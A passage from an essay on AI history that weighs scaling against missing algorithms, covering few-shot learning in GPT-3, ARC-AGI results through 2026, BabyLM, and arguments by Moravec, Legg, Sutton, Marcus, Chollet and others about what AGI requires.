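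Frostbite, the game that made the gap between humans and agents famous, was not among them. EfficientZero closed that gap on average, but in Frostbite it scored only about 296 points, against 65 for random play and 4,335 for the professional, or roughly 5% on the common scale.

EfficientZero brought little progress toward general ability. Each copy still played one game, and none could take on a new goal described in a sentence. Someone who thinks AGI requires a missing algorithm can fairly reply that EfficientZero was not that algorithm. The test limits hours of play but not how the player learns, and EfficientZero got its result from heavy computation on each frame, while people use what they already know about ice and bears. But in 2016, the ratio of machine to human hours of play was the most quotable evidence that something essential was missing. If an agent can close most of that gap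 without coming any closer to AGI, the ratio was a poor measure of how far away AGI was.

Larger networks also helped agents learn from little data. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached better-than-human scores on Atari 100k with a simpler agent descended from DQN. Much of the gain came from a larger network, together with changes that kept it from overfitting to so little play.

### Few-shot learning in GPT-3

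GPT-3 came out between these two Atari results, and nobody had designed it to learn from small samples. With its parameters θ frozen, it gets k worked examples in the prompt, followed by a question x. The answer y comes from

p(y | x₁, y₁, …, x_k, y_k, x; θ).

Ordinary training would use the examples to change θ. Here they affect the answer only as part of the text that the model continues, so their effect ends when the prompt is removed. Brown and colleagues described this as learning on two levels. The pretraining data contains many passages in which a pattern repeats, such as lists, translations and exam papers, and training the model to predict them favors a general ability to continue patterns. The model then applies that ability to the examples in the prompt.

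They included tasks that the training text was unlikely to have covered directly:

| Task for GPT-3 | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Removing stray symbols from inside a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

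The model had not simply memorised the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. Skill at arithmetic also depended strongly on model size, since the next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. In a test that resembled research on children, they defined an invented word once and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence, which it generally did well.

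The failures are just as informative. A person who understands carrying can add five-digit numbers as reliably as three-digit ones, only more slowly, and so could a short program. GPT-3 had something less general than the procedure. Lake's group had said that a learner should recover the process behind its examples, and on this evidence GPT-3 often did not. (The backwards words are a special case, because the model receives tokens and never sees the spelling directly.)

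### Delivered, or paid for in advance?

There is a good case that scaling had achieved what researchers who favored other approaches wanted. A user could show one model a handful of examples of almost any text task and get a useful answer. The same network handled all the tasks, which no Omniglot system or Atari agent had managed, and its designers had not supplied a theory of any of them. One of the three principles from 2015, using earlier learning to speed up later learning, had emerged on its own from pretraining.

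The opposing case is that GPT-3 needed few examples only because it had already trained on 225 billion words of text, more than any person could read. Brown and colleagues themselves were unsure whether the model learned new tasks from the prompt or only recognised tasks from its training.

Later experiments found that models use the examples in a prompt both to recognise a task and to learn something new. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) took prompts for classification tasks and replaced the correct answers with random ones. Accuracy barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3, so the models had mostly been using the examples to identify what kind of task and answer to expect. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the answers, for instance by labelling positive film reviews negative. Small models ignored the reversal, while the largest followed it. Models can therefore learn from a prompt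 even when it contradicts their training, and larger models are better at this.

Part of the disagreement is about how to count prior knowledge. BPL learned from one example after its designers had supplied a theory of handwriting. People do it after years of life, with brains shaped by evolution. Nobody in these experiments learned quickly from nothing, so it is more useful to ask who supplies the prior knowledge, and how often. Researchers have to supply it to BPL again for each new field, while a company uses text and compute to train GPT-3 once and can then reuse the model for every later task.

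The number of examples in the prompt is the relevant count for forecasting how fast a finished system picks up an unfamiliar task. Who can build such a system, and how much it costs, depends instead on the 225 billion words of training text. In that respect, GPT-3 did not support the expectation that AGI could be built on an ordinary computer.

### Puzzles that nobody has practised

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, released a test in 2019 that was meant to be hard to prepare for in advance. In each task of the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the usual number of pairs as two to six.

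For years, results on this test supported the sceptics of scale. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, released four years later and trained with much more compute, scored about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Larger pretraining runs had not been enough, but further training with reinforcement learning helped.

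There is also a public contest in which programs must run offline on limited hardware. Its organiser, ARC Prize (2025), reported that the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. Faisal (2026) writes in *ARC Prize 2026* that in the results of 4 December 2026, the winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

Small models have done surprisingly well on these puzzles, which is the most encouraging recent result for learning from little data. Cognizant trained a network of 75 million parameters from scratch, on ARC puzzles alone, in about four hours on one GPU. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 17% on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program by Case and Danger that uses no neural network. The program searches for short rules that explain the grids, and it solved 13.33% of the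 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each. These systems resemble BPL in their strengths and limits. Because their designers built in the structure of the puzzles, they are cheap and quick but good for little else, although Case and Danger did adapt theirs to find equations in data.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is closer to Frostbite. It puts an agent into a small turn-based game without telling it the rules or even the goal. The score counts how many actions the agent needs compared with a person. If a person takes h actions on a level and the agent takes a, the level is worth (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1, so an agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. The person in question was at first the second-best of ten newcomers, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The best scores under the standard test conditions rose like this:

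| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

In the spring, the models often mistook new games for familiar ones. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout. One would expect this kind of failure from a system whose apparent quickness came from recognising things it had seen before.

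Some of the low scores resulted from the standard test conditions, which let a model keep only the notes it chooses to write between moves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game once it could also keep its earlier reasoning. Under the standard conditions, no leading model had got past the first level of that game. With a similar setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%.

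ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in that arrangement, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Lake and colleagues would have wanted this comparison. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten people, and the count excludes the model's reasoning between actions. Still, a machine now needs less experience than an ordinary person in a game with unfamiliar rules.

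Astra wrote down the objects and rules of each game in its own compact notation. When it had access to a computer, it also wrote a small program for each game, such as a maze solver to which it later added rules for combat. This closely resembles what Lake's group had called for, a learner that explains a few observations by building a causal model out of reusable parts. The group was right that this skill mattered, but doubted that networks would acquire it unless researchers worked on it directly. Later evidence suggests they were wrong about this, though the laboratories have not disclosed everything that went into training, so direct work on the skill can't be ruled out.

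Claude Opus 5 was the first of these models to be developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. When Guanghan Ning tested it on a private set of puzzle games, it improved on the previous Opus by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. So the model may already have known the style of the ARC-AGI-3 games, even if the games themselves were new to it, and some of its gain would then again come from earlier training rather than from learning during the games. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of AGI, since the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

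### Language from a child's share of words

These models were all trained on large amounts of data, so we can't tell from them whether a small amount would be enough. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest since 2023, tests this for language. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), its two main tracks allow 100 million and 10 million words of training text, while ordinary models get trillions. A child who hears 6 million words a year would take about 17 years to hear 100 million and 20 months to hear 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese.

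Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported after the first contest that, on the contest's tests, which lean heavily towards grammar, the winners had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Models can therefore learn grammar without an internet's worth of text. The winning design was a modified transformer, not a new kind of learner. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on simple text before harder text, but this mostly did not help.

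A competing model that can write grammatical English still lacks most of what made GPT-3 interesting, such as facts, arithmetic and the ability to pick up a task from a prompt. 100 million words may not contain enough information about the world. A child also sees, touches and gets answers to questions, so comparing the two by word count alone puts the model at a disadvantage.

In the second contest, in 2024, the amount of text was capped, but Michael Hu and colleagues found that the entries' average performance still rose strongly with the compute used in training. Teams could use more compute by training larger models or by going over the same text many times. Neither side of the old argument had much reason to expect this result. If the pattern holds for better algorithms too, a machine that learns from as few words as a child might still need a very large computer.

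## Public arguments for scale and for a missing algorithm

Researchers had long disagreed in public about whether AI lacked computing power or ideas. Their essays and talks can be dated, critics answered many of them, and most of their predictions have since been tested. Several texts that people remember as early arguments for scale describe something quite unlike GPT-3.

### Moravec and the price of a brain

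The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put a number on the computing power a human mind needs:

1. The retina of the eye makes about a million detections of edges and movements, ten times a second.
2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion instructions a second.
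4. Computing power per dollar is doubling every year or so, which puts that much power into a $1,000 machine in the 2020s.

Moravec attributed AI's poor record to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, but AI laboratories could afford only small machines, and their programs still ran at about a million instructions a second, "barely insect power". Once the power available to AI programs began to double every year, they became able to read text and recognise speech.

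Moravec's forecast for the 2020s covers only hardware. He expected machines to master the last human skills, such as moving around and dealing with people, "within another half century", or by about 2048. In *Rise of the Robots*, he likewise expected machines to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050. His estimate of the brain's computing power also grew over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls a 1970s figure of one trillion operations a second, which seemed "horribly pessimistic" at the time but was a hundredth of his later estimate. *Hans Moravec*, a page on a fan-made wiki, gives his 1988 forecast as human-level AI by 2010. It adds that he got the growth in processing power almost exactly right, so he evidently predicted hardware much better than he predicted what computers would do.

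The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec's evidence came from a biased selection of fields. Chess, image analysis and speech recognition had improved in step with computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought processor speed was the limit there, and had worked instead on problems where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs fast computers "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", which he hoped a future robot industry would gather bit by bit. Hanson had identified a real bottleneck, but neither he nor Moravec suggested that a program might get the knowledge by reading what people had already written.

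Hanson also asked whether, if computing power sets the pace, it would make sense to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec calculated that a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would reach full AI in year 20. Ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each would have enough computing power for it by year 14, for about half the money. He still rejected the plan, because progress also takes luck and ten people can't make enough attempts.

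The hardware Moravec forecast arrived on time, if we count simple, low-precision operations as instructions. In September 2020 Nvidia began selling a $699 graphics card that it rated at about 119 trillion of these operations a second. Branwen thought that year that Moravec's forecasts were holding up. But a machine with the computing power Moravec attributed to the brain would have needed 100 years to train GPT-3, even at perfect efficiency. Matching the brain's speed is enough to run a mind that already exists, but it is a poor guide to how much computation is needed to produce one.

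Moravec predicted part of this. He expected factories to train programs on large amounts of data, using supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, and then to copy the result into every robot. Training GPT-3 on a machine of that size would have taken about five weeks. This is close to how companies now train and distribute models, but Moravec doubted that factories would use neural networks. He wrote in his replies that more specialised designs seemed "much superior" for robots. Of the four claims, he made only the first, that more compute helps, and he made it in a very strong form.

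### Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, reviewed his predictions on his blog every year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. A desktop computer with two good graphics cards could already do about 10¹³. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". He thought more power would still help researchers search for algorithms and let them use inefficient ones.

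Legg thought neuroscience was showing what the algorithms should look like. The brain appeared to use a form of reinforcement learning that computer scientists already knew, which he took as a strong hint to designers of AGI. He thought the cortex was the hard part, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce layered models that could do its job, able to learn patterns over time and generate new ones. He put the most likely date for human-level AGI at 2025 and the mean at 2028, and was 90% confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036.

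In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be so confident when people of similar ability disagreed, and named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered "Let's hope that he's right", and added that cognitive science seemed to him more like philosophy than science. Tenenbaum later co-wrote the 2015 paper on learning letters from one example and the 2016 critique of DeepMind's Atari agent.

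At the end of 2011 Legg also predicted that the next eight years would produce an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 separate programs could do each of these things, but no single system did them all. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, though it could not process sound. When asked what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was within five years, Legg suggested a machine that learns a very wide range of games from raw perception and applies what it learns in one game to others. DeepMind spent much of the next decade working towards such a machine.

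Legg's hardware prediction was slightly early, since the first machine to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test did so in 2022. Whether computing power was still the obstacle depends on the computer. A desktop of the kind he described would take about 1,000 years to train GPT-3, while a supercomputer of the size he predicted for 2020 would take less than four days. His date for AGI still looks reasonable in late 2026. But Legg was only partly an advocate of scale. He accepted that more compute helps, but he also believed that there was a hardware overhang and that the algorithm was still to come, as Sutskever did in his July 2017 email.

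### Sutskever on stage

Sutskever made his boldest public argument for size before OpenAI existed. In December 2014 he presented a translation system at NIPS, the main conference on neural networks, and told the audience that with a large dataset and a very big network, "success is guaranteed". He reasoned that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so in a tenth of a second a person has time for only about ten sequential steps of neural processing. A ten-layer network also takes ten steps. He concluded that if a person can do something in a tenth of a second, such as recognising a face, a big enough ten-layer network can do it too, and training on enough examples should find the right settings.

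The last step assumes that training will find good settings if they exist. This isn't guaranteed, but it has mostly proved true. However, the argument covers only what people do at a glance, and it requires a collection of examples with the right answers. It supports the claim that more data and compute help, but it doesn't explain how a network would plan, prove a theorem or do anything else that takes a person an hour.

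Sutskever looked elsewhere for those abilities. In February 2018, four months before GPT-1, he lectured on OpenAI's work in a course on AGI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He covered self-play and meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. He presented games as the way to general ability, as he did in his emails.

### Karpathy's six routes

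Andrej Karpathy's 2017 talk "Where will AGI come from?" contains the clearest early description of what OpenAI would later do, together with a reason to doubt that anyone knew it would work. Karpathy ranked six routes to AGI by how promising he thought they were:

1. Artificial life, in which agents compete in a rich simulated world until intelligence evolves, as it did on Earth.
2. "Something not on our radar".
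3. Supervised learning, which means recording people as they do all kinds of tasks and training a large network to imitate them.
4. Unsupervised learning, which means training a large network to compress a huge amount of data from the internet.

Behind these came AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer can run exactly, and the simulation of a brain.

Compressing text and predicting it are the same task. If a model gives probability p to the next token, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. GPT-3's predicted loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 2.5 bits, compared with about 32 bits per token in a plain text file. The fourth route was therefore the same recipe as GPT, described a year before GPT-1 was released.

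It was hard to see why a program that compresses the internet would do anything useful. With GPT-3, in 2020, a user could describe a task in the prompt and have the model carry it out by continuing the text. Before that result, it was reasonable to see a good compressor as one component of a system whose other parts had yet to be built.

Karpathy had worked at OpenAI and could explain the idea well, yet he ranked it below an option that nobody had thought of yet. A few months later, in January 2018, he wrote to Musk that compute might even be sufficient for AGI. This is consistent with his ranking, because evolving intelligence from scratch would take more compute than anything else on the list. Of the four claims, he firmly held that more compute helps, and perhaps that it was the main route to AGI. He had not decided that AGI would come through text.

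Karpathy still doesn't think scale is enough. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a listener's paraphrase of his 2025 interview, he argued that larger models and more reinforcement learning will not enable models to keep learning after training or to reflect on what they have learned. He thinks those abilities would need new algorithms, although he also expects progress from better data and hardware.

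### The Bitter Lesson and two replies

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the most famous argument for compute. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, claimed that the same pattern recurs throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which always helps at first and is satisfying, but then progress stalls. Eventually someone does better with a general method that uses far more computation. Sutton's explanation was that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed.

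Sutton's examples are chess, where deep search defeated Kasparov; Go, where search and self-play succeeded twenty years later; speech recognition, where statistical methods beat rules about words and the vocal tract; and computer vision. He picked them because they fit his argument, and he doesn't look in the essay for cases where more computation achieved little. The examples are strong evidence that general methods can win after a long delay, but weaker evidence that they always do.

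Sutton's essay came out on 13 March 2019, a month after GPT-2, which it does not mention. He names search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily", and praises large training sets only once, in the passage on speech. He gives no curve relating compute to performance and does not suggest that predicting broad data would produce unexpected abilities. He asserts that compute helps and that exploiting it is the main way to make progress, but leaves the specific method open. He ends by asking for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", a remark that could count against language models. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that he had been giving versions of the essay's argument for at least a year before publishing it, with the old rule-based AI in mind.

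The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He had just attended a workshop on deep learning at the National Academy of Sciences, where the fashionable view was that networks need more built-in structure, "something of a backlash" against Sutton's position. This is one person's impression of one meeting, but it suggests that many specialists were moving away from pure scale three years after AlphaGo.

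Most of Brooks's six objections amount to saying that the human work had moved rather than disappeared. Image networks succeeded because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, and making the networks learn this from data would increase the computation needed "by many orders of magnitude". People also had to design a suitable network for nearly every new problem, collect and label the data, and perhaps build new chips for each kind of network. One network had mistaken a stop sign with some tape on it for a speed limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red.

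This was a fair description of 2019, but much of it soon went out of date. *The Scaling Hypothesis* points to transformers trained at large scale, which by late 2020 rivalled the best specialised image systems with far less built-in knowledge of pictures. The same basic design worked for text, images and sound, so researchers did not need a new network or type of chip for each problem. Brooks still has a point about data, which people put a great deal of work into choosing and cleaning.

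Brooks also objected to the resources that neural networks required. A network may need billions of examples where people need only a handful. Only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs, which Brooks called unsustainable. Some chip designers were reporting that a chip's computing power now took twenty years to double, up from one. A self-driving car's computers needed 2,500 watts, while a brain runs on 20.

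Brooks was right that individuals and universities would fall behind and that electricity would become a problem, but these did not stop progress as he expected. Nvidia's leading training chip of 2020 was about 15 times as fast as that of 2016, doubling in speed roughly once a year, partly because of the specialised circuits he distrusted. The rest of the growth in computing power came from companies spending more money on it.

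Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, sent a friendlier reply, which Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, quotes at length. Welling started from a standard result in statistics. The expected error of a learner is

error = bias² + variance + noise,

where bias is the error from assumptions that don't fit the world, and variance is the error from reacting to accidents in the training data. Building in human knowledge lowers the variance, and raises the bias if the knowledge is wrong. With a lot of data, the variance is small anyway, so the built-in knowledge is unnecessary. With little data, "you will need to use human-knowledge to fill the gaps". Welling's example of the second situation was the self-driving car, which rarely meets the accidents that it must avoid. For AGI, he expected to need reinforcement learning with a model of how the world works.

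Welling's reply has held up better than Brooks's because Welling specified when Sutton should be right. Scale worked for language, which had enough data, while robotics had too little and progressed more slowly. But Welling seems to have treated the amount of data for each task as fixed. GPT-3 got around the shortage of data for small tasks by learning from text unrelated to them.

### What Lake and Marcus thought was missing

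Sutton's opponents argued that more computation could not supply certain things. Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman made the most detailed case in their 2016 paper, which compared human and machine hours at the game Frostbite. They distinguished recognising patterns, which means learning which outputs go with which inputs, from building models of what caused the things we see. People can use such models to explain what they see, imagine changes and plan. The paper argued that people build them by drawing on early knowledge and reusing familiar parts. Infants, for example, expect objects to persist and to move along continuous paths, and a person who knows wheels and motors can quickly understand an unfamiliar vehicle. People also learn to learn, so that earlier tasks make later ones easier.

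They supported this with failures of the best systems of the time. One network was about as good as people at judging whether a tower of blocks would fall, but it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes for that single task, all showing towers of two to four blocks. A program that wrote captions for photographs recognised the objects in a picture of a crashing aeroplane but described the plane as parked on the tarmac.

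Nobody seems to have doubted these observations, but researchers disagreed about whether a network would acquire such abilities by itself if its training were large and varied enough. Matthew Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, came to think that networks would learn to learn in this way. His group trained networks with memory on series of related tasks and found that the ability appeared whichever design they used. "You can't stop it," he said, in a passage quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

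Branwen's essay also suggests why a large network might learn more than shallow patterns. A large network contains a huge number of possible smaller solutions. Those that memorise examples are the easiest to find, so they dominate early in training and in small experiments. But a solution that memorised every sum on the internet would have to be enormous, while one that actually does arithmetic stays the same size. With enough varied data, training should therefore favour the one that does arithmetic. GPT-3 supports this only partly, since it added two-digit numbers perfectly but failed at most five-digit ones. Branwen was also explaining a result that was already known.

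By 2023 GPT-4 could explain why a photograph of an old-fashioned monitor plug attached to a phone was funny, which requires knowing what the objects are for. Lake and his co-authors had found a real gap, but pretraining a transformer to predict the next token narrowed it.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was more pessimistic. "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", from January 2018, lists ten concerns and argues that deep learning must be combined with other techniques to reach AGI, above all methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. His example was the made-up word "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can say at once whether they have a schmister.

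| Marcus's concern in 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs too much data | True of training, mostly false of a finished model |
| Learns shallowly and transfers little | Largely overtaken, since one model handles tasks of almost every kind |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Overtaken in practice, as models write long programs and proofs |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Largely overtaken |
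| Is not transparent | Still true, despite progress |
| Is poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Changed, because models absorb knowledge from text and users can add more in the prompt |
| Cannot tell causation from correlation | Disputed in theory, less of an obstacle in practice |
| Assumes a stable world | Still true in that the parameters do not change during use |
| Gives answers that nobody can fully trust | Still true, except where a computer can check the answer |
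| Is hard to engineer with | Partly true, because companies build on models but can't guarantee what they will do |

Marcus's schmister example was out of date within two and a half years, when GPT-3 used invented words correctly after reading one definition. His concerns about ability have generally fared badly, though those about reliability have held up. These concerns described deep learning as it stood in 2018 and were not forecasts, but his remedy did contain one. He expected that researchers would have to design a way to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. He can fairly point out that the best systems now use calculators, program code and proof checkers, which do manipulate symbols by rules, but large networks have mostly learned when to use such tools through training.

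### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, criticized how both sides measured progress. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (November 2019) he argued that skill at a task doesn't show intelligence, because a developer can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A system's skill at Dota after 45,000 years of practice, for example, shows only what that much practice can achieve. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks.

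Leaving out the averaging over different courses of training, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × GD / (P + E) ].

Here w is the value of reaching a given skill at the task. GD, the generalisation difficulty, measures how far the task goes beyond the situations met in training. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant new information it received. Chollet measures GD, P and E by the lengths of computer programs. P, for example, is high if the system already contains most of the shortest program that solves the task.

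Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with w = 1 and GD = 0.5, so they would get equal results on an ordinary test of skill. Both start with P = 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second wastes most of its experience, so it needs 4.9 and scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1.

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. Chollet made the ARC puzzles as a practical substitute. They assume only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as an understanding of objects, counting and simple geometry, so that people and machines start with roughly the same prior knowledge, P.

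Treating a language model's pretraining as knowledge it had at the start doesn't remove the penalty, because P and E are both in the denominator. But the formula counts only information that is relevant to the task. Most of GPT-3's training text has no bearing on any one task, so the penalty for each task is much smaller than it would be if all 225 billion words counted. Advocates of scale could therefore accept Chollet's definition and still expect large models to do well by it.

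No result can refute the definition, because it is not a forecast. The accompanying expectation, that scaling up existing methods would not solve the puzzles, looked right for five years and then proved wrong, although reinforcement learning after pretraining played a large part in solving them. Whether the definition is useful depends on what someone wants to know. A business that wants its accounts done cares about skill, while someone asking how a machine will cope in a situation nobody prepared it for has good reason to care about efficiency.

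### Doubts from the founders of deep learning

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, had done as much as anyone to make neural networks work. In September 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to change each parameter to reduce the error. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said. He did not think the brain learned that way, and added that people clearly don't need all that labelled data.

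A month later Hinton and two colleagues published a new kind of network built from "capsules", groups of units that track an object's position and angle. They hoped it would recognise objects from new viewpoints without seeing thousands of examples. In 2019 Clark reported on a team at the University of Moratuwa that had used capsules to generate variations of handwritten characters. With only 200 samples, their system came close to the best results on letters and digits, but it did very badly with 200 samples of clothing pictures, which vary more. Capsules never replaced ordinary networks.

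Hinton had complained about labelled data and backpropagation together, but the two complaints turned out to be separable. GPT-3 needed no labelled data, although it was still trained by backpropagation, like its predecessors. In 2020 Hinton joked that extrapolating from GPT-3 suggested the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters".

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, came closer to predicting how GPT-3 would learn. In a December 2016 lecture, he compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He based the comparison on how much information each method gives the learner. A reward provides a few bits once in a while, a label provides perhaps 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting the missing parts of a video provides millions.

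AlphaGo Zero's five million games gave it about five million bits of reward, one for each win or loss, though it also learned from its own search. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 50,000 and so worth up to about 15.6 bits, for a total of up to 4.7 trillion bits.

LeCun thus accepted much of the third claim, that predicting broad data is how a machine gets most of its knowledge. But he wanted machines to learn how the world works by predicting video, which he thought needed new methods. A video can continue in many ways, and a network that must produce a single next frame tends to produce a blurred average of them. Text avoids this problem because a model can give a separate probability to every token in its vocabulary. LeCun was right about the principle but expected it to succeed first with video, where it was harder to apply. He has not changed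 his mind about text. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s AI models* (2026) counts him and Sutton among the researchers who call language models a dead end.

### Sutton against language models

Sutton is on that list even though people often cite his essay as a reason to build larger language models. He explained his position to Patel in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but in ordinary conversation it gets no feedback afterwards on whether its answer was right. It also does not change when events turn out differently than expected. An animal tries things, sees what happens and learns for as long as it lives. Sutton thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding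 human intelligence.

Patel objected that models do notice their own mistakes while solving maths problems, and that reinforcement learning had given them a goal in mathematics, where they had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a matter of computation, while facts about the world have to be learned from experience. Patel then asked why one couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton said that nothing rules this out in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it and lose to methods that scale better.

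So far the evidence supports Patel's suggestion. The most capable systems of 2026 are language models trained further with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and their abilities extend well beyond mathematics competitions. Sutton wrote the best-known essay on scaling but did not foresee language models, the best-known example of it. He has conceded that the success of neural networks at language "wasn't expected" and that language had seemed different.

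His complaint about learning after training has held up better. In the podcast with Sequoia Capital, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They used enormous computation, but they depend on human knowledge from a finite internet, and he expects that dependence to hold them back. Laboratories now generate more training data by computer, which Sutton called "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. His former student Khurram Javed added that people must still decide which synthetic data is good. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that the newest self-driving car companies train largely in simulation, and Javed asked how many engineers it takes to build and correct each simulator. Welling had expected that engineers would have to fill such gaps with their own knowledge.

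In July 2026 Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning from experience. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that they hope to run it on 20 watts, the power a brain uses. According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton says the design can't be built yet and that AGI may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

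The plan revives the old hope of AGI from little data on a small machine. At the efficiency of Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, a 20-watt machine could perform about 28 trillion operations a second. Under the rule that training takes six operations per parameter per token, a trillion-parameter network could then learn from fewer than five tokens a second, about the speed at which a person reads. (This ignores the considerable energy needed to move the parameters in and out of memory.) Microsoft's small Phi models train on up to 10 trillion tokens, which Oak's agent would take about 67,000 years to process at this rate.

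*Headroom for AI development* estimates that people are four orders of magnitude more data-efficient than models like Phi, and argues that a better choice of training text is unlikely to explain the gap. An algorithm that closed it completely would reduce the 67,000 years to a little under seven.

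## Expert surveys and numerical forecasts

Most researchers don't publish essays or give talks, and those who do usually want to persuade somebody, so finding out how many people held a view requires a survey. Several groups ran surveys between 2012 and 2019, but they mainly asked when machines would match people and seldom asked what would make it happen.

### What experts thought would help, 2012 and 2013

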